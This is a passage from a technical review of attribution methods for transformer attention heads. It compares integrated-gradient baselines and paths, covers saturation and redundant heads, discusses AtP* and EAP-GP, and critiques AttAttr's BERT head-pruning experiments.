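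Single-head scores are therefore useful for finding out what happens if one head is removed and everything else stays, while joint scores are useful for dividing a whole layer's contribution fairly among its heads, according to the axioms of integrated gradients. Joint scores also reflect how a head behaves while the rest of its layer is weak, so they might detect the importance of redundant heads.

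### The objection that zero attention is not neutral

In *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*, Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026) argue that AttAttr's baseline makes its scores hard to interpret. They built a small attention model that detects when a person switches tasks. Its input is a sequence of events recorded by smart glasses, such as blinks and head movements, and they wanted to know which events each decision depends on.

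They set two requirements for the output at the baseline. It should be neutral, so that positive scores count for a prediction and negative scores against it. It should also be the same in every case, so that equal scores mean equal shifts from a common level. They argue that AttAttr meets neither requirement. They describe it as scaling one head at a time while the other heads stay active, so the output at the baseline still includes the other heads' contributions and differs from head to head. Residual connections also carry the input past the attention step, so the text influences the output even when all attention weights are zero. They conclude that the completeness property "no longer holds consistently".

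Completeness still holds, because its proof works for any baseline and for both paths. But this argument casts doubt on whether the scores can be interpreted as contributions measured from a state of no information.

The published formula for AttAttr scales all the heads in a layer together. Hao and colleagues write $F(\alpha A)$ and define $A$ as the maps of all heads in the layer, whereas Ouyang and colleagues describe the method with $F(\alpha A_h)$, which scales the map of a single head. The released code's attribution command takes an example number but no head number, which fits scaling the heads together, although the program could also loop over them internally. By Hao and colleagues' formula, all twelve heads of a layer share one baseline output on a given text, so the complaint that the baseline differs from head to head applies only between layers or between texts.

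Even on single-head paths, the scores would still be comparable despite different baseline outputs. Each score is the drop from the same actual output, $F(A)$, when one head is missing. The baseline outputs differ because some heads matter more than others, which is what the scores are supposed to measure.

The objection about skip connections is correct, but its importance depends on the purpose. Pruning a layer's heads leaves the residual connection and the other layers in place, so the right comparison is the model with those parts active rather than a neutral state. The objection is stronger when the goal is to explain a whole prediction, because a layer's attribution maps leave out everything the rest of the network can do without that layer's attention.

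### A neutral baseline and its price

Ouyang and colleagues address this by changing the model to use a single attention head with no skip connection around it. When the attention weights are zero, the head then outputs zero for any input, so the layers above it always produce the same number. They measured this number as 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1 and considered it close enough to the middle to be neutral.

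The architecture makes this number constant but not necessarily neutral, since its value depends on what the network learned. It is also unclear what value would be neutral. Task switches occur in 33.7% of the two-second windows in the data, so the best output for a model with no information about a window would be about 0.34, not 0.5.

A constant baseline makes individual maps easy to read. In one window, the wearer's head stays still for a long time, and the model's output is 0.001. The attributions to this event sum to −0.423, the entire difference between that output and the baseline output of 0.424. The maps are also fairly stable. Ouyang and colleagues trained 165 copies of the model on different subsets of the participants and with different random seeds, and the agreement between the copies' maps was 0.744, where 1 is perfect. They did not compute maps for a version with several heads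 or a skip connection, so this result doesn't show that the neutral baseline caused the agreement.

It is also uncertain how much the single head and the missing skip connection reduce performance, because none of the comparisons isolates their effect. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.909, which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random window with a task switch than to a random window without one. Two neural networks that process the raw signals reached 0.915 and 0.918, but neither difference was statistically significant across the 11 participants. A standard transformer encoder reached only 0.884, but it received the order of the events without their timing or duration.

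The remedy takes much more compute for BERT because it would require training a new model from scratch. The attributions would then explain the new model instead of BERT. With one head per layer, there would also be no heads within a layer to compare.

Half of the remedy is unnecessary on a joint path, which already switches off all the heads of a layer at the baseline. For a BERT classifier, one could even keep the skip connections by gating each of the 144 heads and scaling all the gates together. When all gates are at zero, no information moves between tokens in any layer. The classifier reads only the CLS vector, which starts out the same for every text, so the baseline output would also be the same for every text. The scores across all layers would then add up to one common total. The drawback is that this path goes further from the model's normal states than AttAttr's does. It also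 wouldn't work for a model that predicts the next word from the last token's vector, because that vector contains the token's own embedding even without attention.

### Starting from uniform attention

Another way to avoid impossible attention maps is to start from a row that gives every token the same weight. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this by scaling the raw scores before the softmax. For a row of raw scores $z$, it computes $p(t) = \mathrm{softmax}(tz)$ for $t$ between 0 and 1. At $t = 0$ all scores are equal, so each of $n$ tokens gets a weight of $1/n$. At $t = 1$ the row has its actual weights, and it sums to one for every $t$.

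They use this path to explain why a head attends to a particular token $s$. The raw scores are sums of contributions from earlier parts of the network. If part $i$ contributes $c_{ij}$ to the score of token $j$, its attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_{is} - \sum_j c_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt .$$

The bracket compares what part $i$ adds to the score of token $s$ with the average of what it adds to all tokens, weighted by their current attention. A part that raises all the scores equally gets zero attribution, because softmax cancels the increase. By completeness, the attributions sum to the actual weight minus $1/n$. With four tokens and a weight of 0.70, the sum is 0.45. Franco and colleagues approximate the integral with 64 steps, then remove the parts with the highest attributions until the weight falls below 1.5 or 2.5 times the uniform weight, depending on the task.

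That method attributes an attention weight, whereas AttAttr attributes the prediction. One could attribute the prediction along the same path, and the attributions would sum to $F(A) - F(U)$, where $U$ is the uniform attention map. This difference measures how much the heads' choice of tokens adds to the prediction, which can be very different from how much the heads themselves add.

For example, suppose two heads both have attention weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the output is linear in these weights. In the selective head, each unit of weight adds 1 to the output on the first token and 0.2 on any other token. In the constant head, each unit adds 0.5 on every token.

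| Head | Sum from zero attention | Sum from uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0 |

With uniform attention as the baseline, the constant head gets a total score of zero, although removing it would lower the output by 0.5. The opposite error can occur with a head that puts nearly all its weight on a sink and outputs almost nothing. Under uniform attention, this head would pass on the value vectors of all the other tokens, so it might get a large score merely for not disturbing the prediction, although removing it would change very little. Zero attention is therefore a better baseline for pruning, even though softmax can't produce rows of zeros.

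Another problem with attributing the prediction to individual raw scores is that adding the same number to every raw score in a row would change the attributions, but not the attention weights or any point on the path. This is because each token pair's attribution would be its raw score times an average gradient. BERT's key vectors include a learned bias that adds such a number to each row, so two copies of BERT that differ only in this bias would make identical predictions but get different scores for the same pair of tokens. The formula of Franco and colleagues avoids this because equal contributions cancel in the bracket.

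The path can also run in a straight line from uniform weights to the actual ones, which keeps the row sums at one without using raw scores. The factor in front of the integral is then $A_{h,ij} - 1/n$, so a pair with exactly the average weight gets a score of zero. Every baseline similarly gives a score of zero to values that equal it. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that a black baseline image mostly fails to highlight dark objects, because their pixels hardly change along the path. This is less of a problem with a baseline of zero attention, since a head passes on little from a token to which it gives almost no weight.

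### Attention from another input

A third option is to take the starting map from a different text. If BERT labels a sentence pair as a contradiction because of the word "don't", one could use the attention maps for the same pair with "do" instead, provided that the tokens line up. Every mixture of the two maps has rows that sum to one. The attributions then add up to the effect of activation patching, which here means replacing the layer's attention maps with those from the other text while keeping the value vectors.

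With a second text, there is also a choice of path between mixing the two inputs and computing the activations from the mix, or mixing the activations directly. *Matryoshka attribution* compares both on MIB, a benchmark for methods that locate the important parts of a language model, and finds that they agree closely. The paper attributes this to activations changing at a fairly steady rate as the input moves from one text to the other.

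But connections that have the same weight in both texts score zero, even if both predictions depend on them. A similar gap arises in *LIG* (2026), which attributes a layer's output to its input token vectors. One of its baselines replaces each token's vector with that of the token receiving the information, so a token's contribution to itself is zero by construction. *LIG* fills the gap by taking the self-contribution from a zero baseline and rescaling it by the ratio of the other tokens' totals under the two baselines.

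Averaging over several baselines makes the result depend less on any one of them. Expected gradients, a method from image classification, weights the baselines equally. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) argues that more informative baselines should count for more. For attention maps, averaging would require one path for each comparison text, and the result would still describe the effect of changing attention rather than removing a head.

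If a neutral output is the main concern, one can search for a baseline that produces it. For the hidden layers of image classifiers, *Best of both worlds* (2021) includes a baseline made of activations close to the actual ones, chosen to make the classifier as uncertain as possible. However, Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a suitable output is not enough. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero, and attributions that start from this picture may reflect the artificial change. An attention map found by searching for an uncertain output could have the same defect.

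## When a single gradient misses an important head

In a saturated state, a head's single-point score is near zero even if removing the head, alone or with others, would change the output a lot. Saturation can come from a confident prediction, redundant heads, or the softmax inside a head, and AttAttr helps more with some of these than with others.

### Where the flatness comes from

When a model is confident in its prediction, small changes to any head barely change the output probability. With two labels, the probability of the correct one is $F = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where the margin $z$ is the difference between the labels' raw outputs (logits). The slope of $F$ in $z$ is $F(1-F)$, which is only 0.001 when $F$ is 0.999. Suppose $z = 7$ and one head contributes 6 of it. Based on the gradient, removing the head would lower the probability by about 0.005. Removing it actually lowers the margin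 to 1 and the probability from 0.999 to 0.731, a drop about 50 times as large as the estimate.

This factor is the same for all heads, so it doesn't change their order on a single example. It matters when averaging over examples, because those on which the model is confident contribute little to the average. Replacing the probability with the loss $-\ln F$ doesn't fix this, since the size of its slope in $z$ is $1 - F$, which is also close to zero. Using the margin itself as the output helps, and in this example its slope predicts the fall of 6 exactly.

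If two heads supply the same information and one copy is enough for the rest of the network, weakening either head changes little, so the gradient can be close to zero for both. This does affect the ranking, because the redundant heads get tiny scores while other heads keep theirs.

The softmax inside a head saturates when one token's raw score is far above the others. That token's attention weight is then close to 1, and small changes to the query or keys barely affect it. The gradient through the query and keys is therefore close to zero, so it misses the earlier heads that supply their content. The gradient for the head's own gate is unaffected because the gate acts after the softmax.

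Single gradients miss important heads in real models. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked GPT-2 to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured each head's effect by activation patching, which replaces the head's activation with its activation on a text where the names are swapped. They then compared this effect with the estimate from attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two activations. This estimate uses the gradient at a single point, but its target is the other text's activation instead of zero. Head 11 in layer 4, which other researchers had already linked to repeated tokens, ranked 7th of 144 heads by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Zhang and Wang attribute such errors to curvature, meaning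 that the gradient changes between the two activations, mostly because of nonlinearities in later layers.

### Two heads that do the same job

A small example shows what the joint path adds when heads are redundant. Suppose the probability of the correct label depends on two heads in the same layer as

$$F = 1 - e^{-4(\xi_1 + \xi_2)} .$$

Either head is nearly sufficient by itself. $F$ is 0.9997 with both heads, 0.982 with only one, and 0 with neither.

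The slope in either gate is $4e^{-4(\xi_1 + \xi_2)}$. At the model's actual state, where both gates are 1, this is $4e^{-8} \approx 0.0013$. On the joint path both gates are at $\alpha$, so the slope is $4e^{-8\alpha}$, and each head gets

$$\int_0^1 4e^{-8\alpha}\,d\alpha = \frac{1 - e^{-8}}{2} \approx 0.50 .$$

| Measure | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the actual state | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.0027 |
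| Fall in $F$ when only this head goes | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| Joint path | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Removing both heads has an effect of 1.00. The gradient underestimates the effect of removing one head by a factor of 13, and of removing both by a factor of about 370. A second-order correction, which also uses the curvature at the actual state, raises the estimate for one head to only 0.004. Ablation gives the exact effect of removing one head, but the two heads' individual effects add up to only 0.036. Integrating gradients along a path that changes only one head has the same problem, because the total equals that head's ablation effect.

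*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of redundancy to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot would have killed him. Because the prisoner still dies if only one soldier is stopped, testing them one at a time makes both look innocent, and their responsibility shows only when both are stopped.

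The joint path divides that shared responsibility equally, but a head's score of 0.50 does not mean that removing it lowers $F$ by 0.50. For a different pair with $F = 0.5\xi_1 + 0.5\xi_2$, the joint path also gives each head 0.50, but removing one lowers $F$ by 0.50, compared with 0.018 for the redundant pair. The joint-path scores therefore show that the redundant pair matters, but finding out whether the model can spare one of the two heads requires an ablation.

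Whether this hurts pruning depends on how many heads one removes. Suppose the redundant pair provides 0.95 of the output, and a third head adds 0.05 on its own:

$$F = 0.95\left(1 - e^{-4(\xi_1+\xi_2)}\right) + 0.05\,\xi_3 .$$

The gradient ranks the pair lowest, at about 0.0013 each, while the joint path gives each of them 0.475 and ranks the third head lowest. The gradient ranking is better for pruning one head, because removing one of the pair lowers the output by 0.017, while removing the third head lowers it by 0.05. For pruning two heads at once, the gradient ranking leads to removing the whole pair, which lowers the output by 0.95. The joint-path ranking leads to removing the third head and one of the pair, which lowers it by 0.067.

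Recomputing the gradient after each removal can avoid the bad outcome without any integration. After one of the pair is removed, the other's slope rises from 0.0013 to 0.07. This is above the third head's 0.05, so the third head is removed next and the output again falls by 0.067 in total. However, this depends on the numbers. If the third head contributed 0.10 and the pair 0.90, the remaining member of the pair would have a slope of 0.066. This is below 0.10, so it would be removed next even though the output depends on it almost entirely. In this example, the joint path therefore has its clearest advantage when someone scores the heads once and then removes many together.

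AttAttr finds this redundancy only between heads in the same layer, because it scales one layer at a time. If the two heads were in layers 5 and 9, each path would leave the other head at full strength, and each head would score only 0.018. This is a serious limitation because some redundancy spans layers. Edin and colleagues cite earlier work on backup heads, which take over when a researcher removes another head. Removing a head can affect only the heads in later layers, so a backup head always comes after the head it replaces, and AttAttr gives the earlier head a low score if its backup is good. Scaling the gates of all 144 heads together would put both heads on the same path.

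### Saturation inside the softmax

AttAttr cannot cure saturation in a head's own softmax, because its path starts after that softmax and never changes the raw scores. Take one row of an attention map, and let $z_j$ be the raw score of token $j$, $p_j$ its attention weight, and $u_j = \partial F/\partial p_j$ the slope of the output in that weight. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j} = p_j \sum_{k \neq j} p_k\,(u_j - u_k).$$

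If $p_j$ is close to 1, all the other weights $p_k$ are close to 0, and so is the slope with respect to $z_j$. AttAttr replaces the slopes $u$ with their averages along the path. Backpropagating these averages through the softmax would still multiply them by the factor that makes the gradient vanish, $p_jp_k$ at the actual attention weights.

The formula also gives a small slope when several tokens share the attention weight and have similar value vectors, because $u_j - u_k$ is then close to zero. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and prove that it can make the gradient with respect to a raw score vanish even when the gradient with respect to the weight is large. In their example, three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Removing the first token's raw score moves all the weight to the second token, so the output stays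 at 1. The output drops to 0 only when both scores are removed.

If this output is also the prediction, AttAttr gives the first two tokens 0.5 each and the third 0. This fairly divides what the weights contribute, since a weight on AttAttr's path can fall without another rising. But it doesn't show which queries and keys made the head attend to those tokens. Finding these requires a path through the softmax, such as the one Franco and colleagues use when they scale the raw scores from zero.

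Edin and colleagues instead change the backward pass. They compute the softmax's gradient as if the attention weights were more even, which brings in tokens with different values and keeps $u_j - u_k$ from cancelling. They aim to estimate the effect of disturbing several scores together. Zhang and Wang tested how well the full method, which also modifies other gradients, predicts the effects of patching single heads. It did worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 model-task combinations. A method that accounts for joint effects may predict single ones poorly, as with the joint path in the two-head example.

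AttAttr can still help when softmaxes in later layers are saturated. If a later head attends to a token because of information from the scaled layer, its softmax may be unsaturated somewhere along the path. The earlier head then gets credit that it would not get from the gradient at the end of the path alone.

### The AtP* correction for queries and keys

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studied attribution patching in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It scored queries, keys, values and head outputs separately at every token position. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it compared the gradient's ranking of these components with the measured effects of patching activations from a prompt about Beijing and China into one about Barcelona and Spain. Many components with large effects ranked low, especially queries and keys. Patching many of these changed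 an attention weight by a large amount, which fits a saturated softmax.

Their correction computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. To score a query, one takes the query from the other text, combines it with the original keys, and computes the new row of attention weights $p^{\text{patch}}$. The estimated change in the loss is

$$\hat I = \sum_j \left(p_j^{\text{patch}} - p_j\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_j}.$$

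Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the raw score of the first is 8 higher, so the first token gets a weight of 0.9997. The query from the other text reverses the difference to −8, and the weight becomes 0.0003. The slope of the softmax at the starting point is 0.00034, and multiplying this by the change of −16 gives a predicted fall of only 0.005. If moving the full weight to the other token raises the loss by 0.5, ordinary attribution patching estimates an effect of 0.003 and the corrected formula estimates 0.50.

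Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass to score all components on a pair of prompts. Applying the correction to all queries and keys adds less computation than two more forward passes. Keys are harder to correct than queries because one key affects the attention of every token that can attend to it. Computing the correction directly for all keys takes time that grows with the cube of the text length. But changing one key changes only one raw score in each row, so all the other weights in that row grow or shrink by a common factor. Kramár and colleagues use this to reduce the growth to the square of the length.

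The full method, AtP\*, also corrects for cancellation, a source of error unrelated to saturation. A component can affect the output directly and through later layers, and these effects may nearly cancel. Suppose they are +1.00 and −0.95, so the true effect is 0.05. If the gradient overstates the size of the second by 5%, the estimate shrinks to 0.0025. AtP\* therefore runs one extra backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. On the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement for attention components came from the query–key correction. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full method for single pairs of prompts, but only the query–key correction for attention components over many prompts, where averaging already makes cancellation less of a problem.

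The AtP\* paper also describes a way to bound what AtP\* still misses. The method patches random subsets of the low-ranked components together, then compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. Interactions between components bias this comparison, because it is meant to estimate the effect of patching one component alone. But the same procedure could find redundant heads. In the two-head example, removing each head with a probability of one half would give each a score of 0.50, the same as on the joint path. This is halfway between 0.018, a head's effect when the other is present, and 0.982, its effect when the other is absent.

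Later work treats AtP\* as a partial remedy. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) describes it as a fix for specific failures, and proposes measuring a few components exactly to correct the estimates for others. In the paper's GPT-2 example, four components account for 80% of attribution patching's error, and the components with wrong estimates are mostly the same from one prompt to the next. Zhang and Wang argue that fixes at the patched component are incomplete because most of the error arises further downstream. They found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and that the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

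That test is weaker evidence about AtP\* than it seems, because the query–key correction computes the new attention weights exactly instead of using local curvature. Zhang and Wang also leave AtP\* out of their error comparison because it scores components of a different size. Their argument still applies to the steps after the softmax, where AtP\* relies on a single gradient and can miss the same redundant heads as any other single-point score.

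### Flat stretches on the path

If the output is flat at the end of the path, it may also be flat along much of the path. The averaged gradient then includes many saturated points, which is the problem integration was supposed to solve.

In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured how much these points matter for three image classifiers. They scaled 2,500 images from zero to their actual values in 200 steps and attributed the logit of the correct class to the pixels. They split each path at the point where the logit had made 90% of its total change. On average, this point came 28% of the way along the path for Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19, so the logit typically changed little over at least the last half of the path.

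By completeness, the attributions from the flat part sum to only 10% of the total, but individually they were larger than those from the steep part. The Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared scores) of the flat part's attribution map was 2.5 times the steep part's for Inception-v3, and 1.8 and 1.7 times for the other two models. Even when Miglani and colleagues split the path at 99% of the change, the flat part had the larger norm in two of the three models.

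These results are compatible because the slope of the output along the path is a sum over all pixels. Large positive and negative terms can cancel in that sum, so the output can be nearly flat even where the gradient is not zero.

Miglani and colleagues conclude that the flat part mostly adds noise. They removed pixels in order of score, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and measured the gap between the two effects on the output. For Inception-v3, the gap was 0.284 with scores from the steep part alone, 0.249 with the full path and 0.157 with the flat part alone. The order was the same in the other two models. Scores from the steep part also changed less when the researchers added small disturbances to the image. But the pixel test may favour the steep part, because it removes pixels by setting them to zero. This makes many of the test images close to the baseline, where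 the steep part of the path also lies.

Large gradients that cancel can also correctly reflect the effect of removing each head. If $F = \xi_1 - \xi_2$, the output is flat along the entire joint path, and integrated gradients scores the heads 1 and −1. These scores match the effects of removal, since removing the first head lowers the output by 1 and removing the second raises it by 1. Discarding the flat part of the path would discard both scores.

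AttAttr has some protection because it uses a probability instead of a logit. With two labels, the probability's gradient contains the factor $F(1-F)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but 0.001 at 0.999, so points where the model is almost certain contribute little. Miglani and colleagues note the same effect, but also that it gives no general protection. If the probability levels off at 0.6, the factor is still 0.24. Their experiments scale pixels, so the size of the effect could be quite different for BERT's attention weights. Recording the probability at AttAttr's 20 points would show where it flattens, without extra computation.

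A flat stretch where the gradient really is zero correctly adds nothing to the integral. The only harm is numerical, since points on that stretch are wasted. In the two-head example, 90% of each score comes from the first 29% of the path. Only five of 20 equally spaced points fall in that part, and the sum gives 0.41 per head instead of 0.50. The completeness check would catch this error, because the scores add up to 0.81 instead of 1.00. Evaluating the gradient at the middle of each interval instead of its end gives 0.497 per head with the same number of points.

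### A path that bends around them

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, try to avoid the flat stretches altogether. They score connections between the components of GPT-2 to find circuits, which are small sets of connections that are enough for a task. Each score compares a connection's activation on an original text with its activation on a corrupted text. For one connection, they plotted the gradient along the straight line between the two activations and found it close to zero in the first and last fifths.

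Their method, EAP-GP, chooses its path step by step. It starts from the original activation and, at each step, moves the activation in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared distance between the model's output and its output with the corrupted activation. It takes five steps by default. The score is the average gradient at the points along this path multiplied by the difference between the original and corrupted activations.

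To test the circuits, Zhang, Dong and colleagues replaced the values of all connections outside each circuit with those from the corrupted text, then measured how much of the full model's performance remained. For a task similar to the Mary and John sentences, they kept 2.5% of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections. The circuit from the bent path preserved 80.1% of the performance, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG, which uses a straight path, and 56.9% for a single gradient. The three methods took 232.5, 49.7 and 12.6 seconds, respectively.

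The bent path's advantage varies a good deal. With only 1% of the connections kept on the same task, the straight path was slightly ahead, at 42.5% against 41.1%. In GPT-2 XL, with 2.4% of the connections kept, the bent path reached 83.0%, the single gradient 82.3% and the straight path 81.3%. The paper's tables are inconsistent for a task about completing a range of years. At the same circuit size in GPT-2 Small, one table gives 99.8% for the bent path and 97.6% for the straight path, while another gives 98.98% and 99.45%.

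It is also doubtful that EAP-GP finds better circuits because it computes a better integral. Integrating along a bent path requires multiplying the gradient at each point by the step taken there and adding the products. EAP-GP instead multiplies the average gradient by the total difference, which is valid only for a straight path followed at constant speed. For example, suppose $F = x^2$, and $x$ stays at 0 for the first half of the path before rising steadily to 1. The average gradient is 0.5, so EAP-GP's formula gives 0.5, although $F$ has risen by 1. The rule for choosing steps also does not guarantee that the path reaches the corrupted activation, because it only brings the outputs closer together. EAP-GP's scores therefore need not satisfy completeness, so their sum cannot be used to check the integration.

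This comparison sampled the straight path at only five points, and the researchers' plot shows that the gradient was close to zero at some of them. The straight path could have been sampled at more than 20 points in the time that EAP-GP takes. A comparison at equal running time would show how much of the gain comes from bending the path and how much from the coarse sampling of the straight one.

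## Scoring and pruning BERT's heads

An attribution map for a text of 128 tokens has 16,384 entries, but pruning needs a single number for each head. Hao and colleagues take the largest entry of the map and average it over examples:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(\mathrm{Attr}_h(A))\big].$$

They attribute the probability of the correct label on 200 examples held out from fine-tuning. They then sort all 144 heads by $I_h$ and remove the lowest first.

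### The largest entry or the sum

An obvious alternative is to add up the map, which gives the integrated gradient of the head's gate. The two rules can put heads in opposite orders, as with these two invented heads:

| Head | Entries of the attribution map | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 and −0.28 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| B | ten entries of 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The sum is a more natural measure for pruning than the maximum because pruning removes a whole head. Head A scores six times as high as head B by the maximum, but B scores 25 times as high as A by the sum. Pruning A removes both of its connections, and their effects nearly cancel. B accounts for 0.50 of its layer's effect on the probability, but pruning by the maximum removes it first.

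The maximum works better than the sum when a head helps on some texts and harms on others. Suppose only one of a head's connections matters, and it scores 0.30 on half of the examples and −0.30 on the rest. The sums average to zero, so the head looks useless, but the maxima average 0.15. Michel and colleagues prevent the same cancellation by averaging absolute values, but a head that lowers the probability of the correct label by 0.10 on every example then scores as high as one that raises it by 0.10. Under the maximum rule, a harmful head ranks near the bottom if it has no large positive entries.

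The maximum also depends on how many tokens the attribution is spread over. If a head in the twelfth layer contributes a total of 0.20, spread evenly, its largest entry is 0.02 with 10 tokens and 0.005 with 40. In the twelfth layer, a head's whole contribution falls into the CLS row, while in lower layers it can spread over all the rows. For equal sums, heads in the twelfth layer will therefore tend to have larger maxima, and a ranking of all 144 heads together will favour them.

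Finally, each entry of an attribution map is an attention weight times another factor. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens has weights of 0.01, so its entries are likely to be small even if the average it computes is useful. The maximum rule therefore partly measures how concentrated a head's attention is. The usual measure of concentration is attention entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ for a row of weights $p_j$, which is low when a few tokens get most of the weight. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) explicitly combines entropy with the Taylor score in one pruning score. AttAttr's maximum mixes the two kinds of information without a way to adjust the balance.

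### Keeping two heads in each layer

In their 2020 experiments, Hao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base-cased, the version of BERT-base that distinguishes capital from lowercase letters, on four datasets. MNLI and RTE are about entailment between two sentences. In MRPC the model decides whether two sentences mean the same, and in SST-2 whether a single sentence is positive or negative.

They first tested whether high-scoring heads matter by removing heads from every layer in order of score. Removing the top two of the twelve heads in each layer, 24 in all, caused an "extreme decrease" in accuracy. Keeping only those 24 and removing the other 120 left an accuracy of nearly 97%.

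This second figure is hard to explain. In a later experiment, Hao and colleagues list the unpruned models' accuracy on each label, and the values range from 65.65% to 92.79%, so none is close to 97%. They may have chosen the heads separately for each example, using its correct label. This would keep the heads that favour the right answer and discard those that favour a wrong one, so accuracy could rise above that of the full model. Nobody could prune a model this way in practice, because it requires knowing the answers. The paper doesn't specify whether they selected heads per example or per dataset.

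The comparison method in this test is also doubtful. Hao and colleagues compare AttAttr with pruning by "average attention scores", which they find has less effect on accuracy. But every row of an attention map sums to one, so the entries of a map for $n$ tokens average exactly $1/n$, whatever the head does. If they averaged over all entries, every head would have the same score and the order of removal would be arbitrary. They may have averaged something else, such as the largest weight in each map, but they give no formula. The large fall in accuracy after removing the top 24 heads is still good evidence that AttAttr finds heads that matter for accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a simpler score would find them too.

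### The comparison with the Taylor score

In the main pruning experiment, Hao and colleagues compare three ways of ranking the heads, all computed on 200 examples: AttAttr, the Taylor score, and accuracy difference, which is the drop in accuracy when one head is removed. They rank all 144 heads together by each method and measure accuracy as they remove more of them.

AttAttr did much better than accuracy difference, but accuracy difference is a weak baseline. With 200 examples, it moves in steps of half a percentage point. If removing a head turns three right answers into wrong ones and one wrong answer into a right one, the head's score is one percentage point, with a standard error of about one percentage point. Ablation would be a stronger baseline if it measured the rise in loss instead of the drop in accuracy.

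Against the Taylor score, Hao and colleagues claim only that AttAttr is competitive. The one result for which they state numbers is on MNLI with 10% of the heads left, where AttAttr keeps an accuracy of approximately 60% and the Taylor score about 40%. (Their text and the caption of their figure disagree about which line colour belongs to which method, so the stated numbers are safer evidence than the curves.)

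Ten per cent of BERT's 144 heads is about 14, or just over one per layer. Guessing among MNLI's three labels would give about 33% accuracy, and the unpruned model gets about 83%. Pruning by the Taylor score removes nearly all of the model's lead over guessing, and pruning by AttAttr removes almost half. Michel and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on MNLI falls sharply once more than about 40% of its heads are removed, so the quoted gap between the two methods comes from a range in which nobody would use either model without further training.

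Hao and colleagues also report no measure of chance variation, neither repeated fine-tuning runs nor a comparison with random pruning. The comparison matters because *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads* found that removing a large fraction of heads at random from Transformer and BERT models had limited effect on accuracy across several language tasks. At moderate pruning levels, a good curve may therefore reflect BERT's redundancy more than the quality of the ranking.

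### Why the gain may not come from integration

It would be natural to credit the 20-percentage-point gap on MNLI to the path, since integration can find redundant heads that a single gradient misses. But the two scores differ in more than the path:

| | AttAttr | Taylor score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | average over 20 points | actual state only |
| From map to number | largest entry | absolute value of the sum |
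| Target | probability of the correct label | loss |

Any of these differences could change the ranking by itself. For example, changing the target from the probability to the loss can reverse the order of two heads scored with single gradients on two examples. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the first example and 0.2 on the second. The slopes of the probability with respect to the first head's gate are 0.09 and 0.01, and those for the second head's gate are 0.02 and 0.04. The first head scores higher on average, at 0.05 against 0.03. Dividing each slope by the probability for that example gives the slopes of the loss. These average 0.075 for the first head and 0.111 for the second, so the second head scores higher.

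On 200 examples, this effect could be large. If BERT gets 83% of them right, that is 166 right and 34 wrong. Suppose the correct label's probability $F$ is 0.99 on each example it gets right and 0.10 on each it gets wrong. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct label's logit has size $1 - F$, which is 0.01 for the right answers and 0.90 for the wrong ones. If the heads move the logit by similar amounts in both groups, the 34 wrong answers account for about 95% of the Taylor score. The ranking then mostly reflects which heads influence the examples BERT gets wrong, and these may not be the heads it needs to get the others right. If the target is the probability instead of the loss, the slope is $F(1 - F)$ and the wrong answers' share falls to 65%, even without integration.

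Integration can give confident examples even more weight, because a layer's attributions on one example sum to $F(A) - F(0)$, which can be large where the model is right and confident. So even if integrating along the path explains part of the gap, it may do so by adding this weight rather than by uncovering redundancy. A single gradient of the logit would also restore the weight of those examples, with much less computation.

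There may be another difference in how scores are made comparable across layers. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) normalised the Taylor score within each layer before ranking all heads together, in a recent language-model experiment that removed 36 heads at once, a quarter of the total. Hao and colleagues mention no such step. Normalisation can matter a great deal when only 14 heads remain, because a ranking that removes every head in one layer may cut off information that the other layers need.

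### An experiment that would isolate the path

Hao and colleagues were runners-up for the best paper award at the AAAI conference in 2021, but there appears to be no independent replication of their pruning comparison. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* applied integrated gradients to BERT's attention weights to analyse what the model had learned, not to prune it. Pruning studies from 2026 still use a single gradient as the standard baseline. Dewage and colleagues, for instance, test their method against four other ways of scoring heads, none of which integrates along a path.

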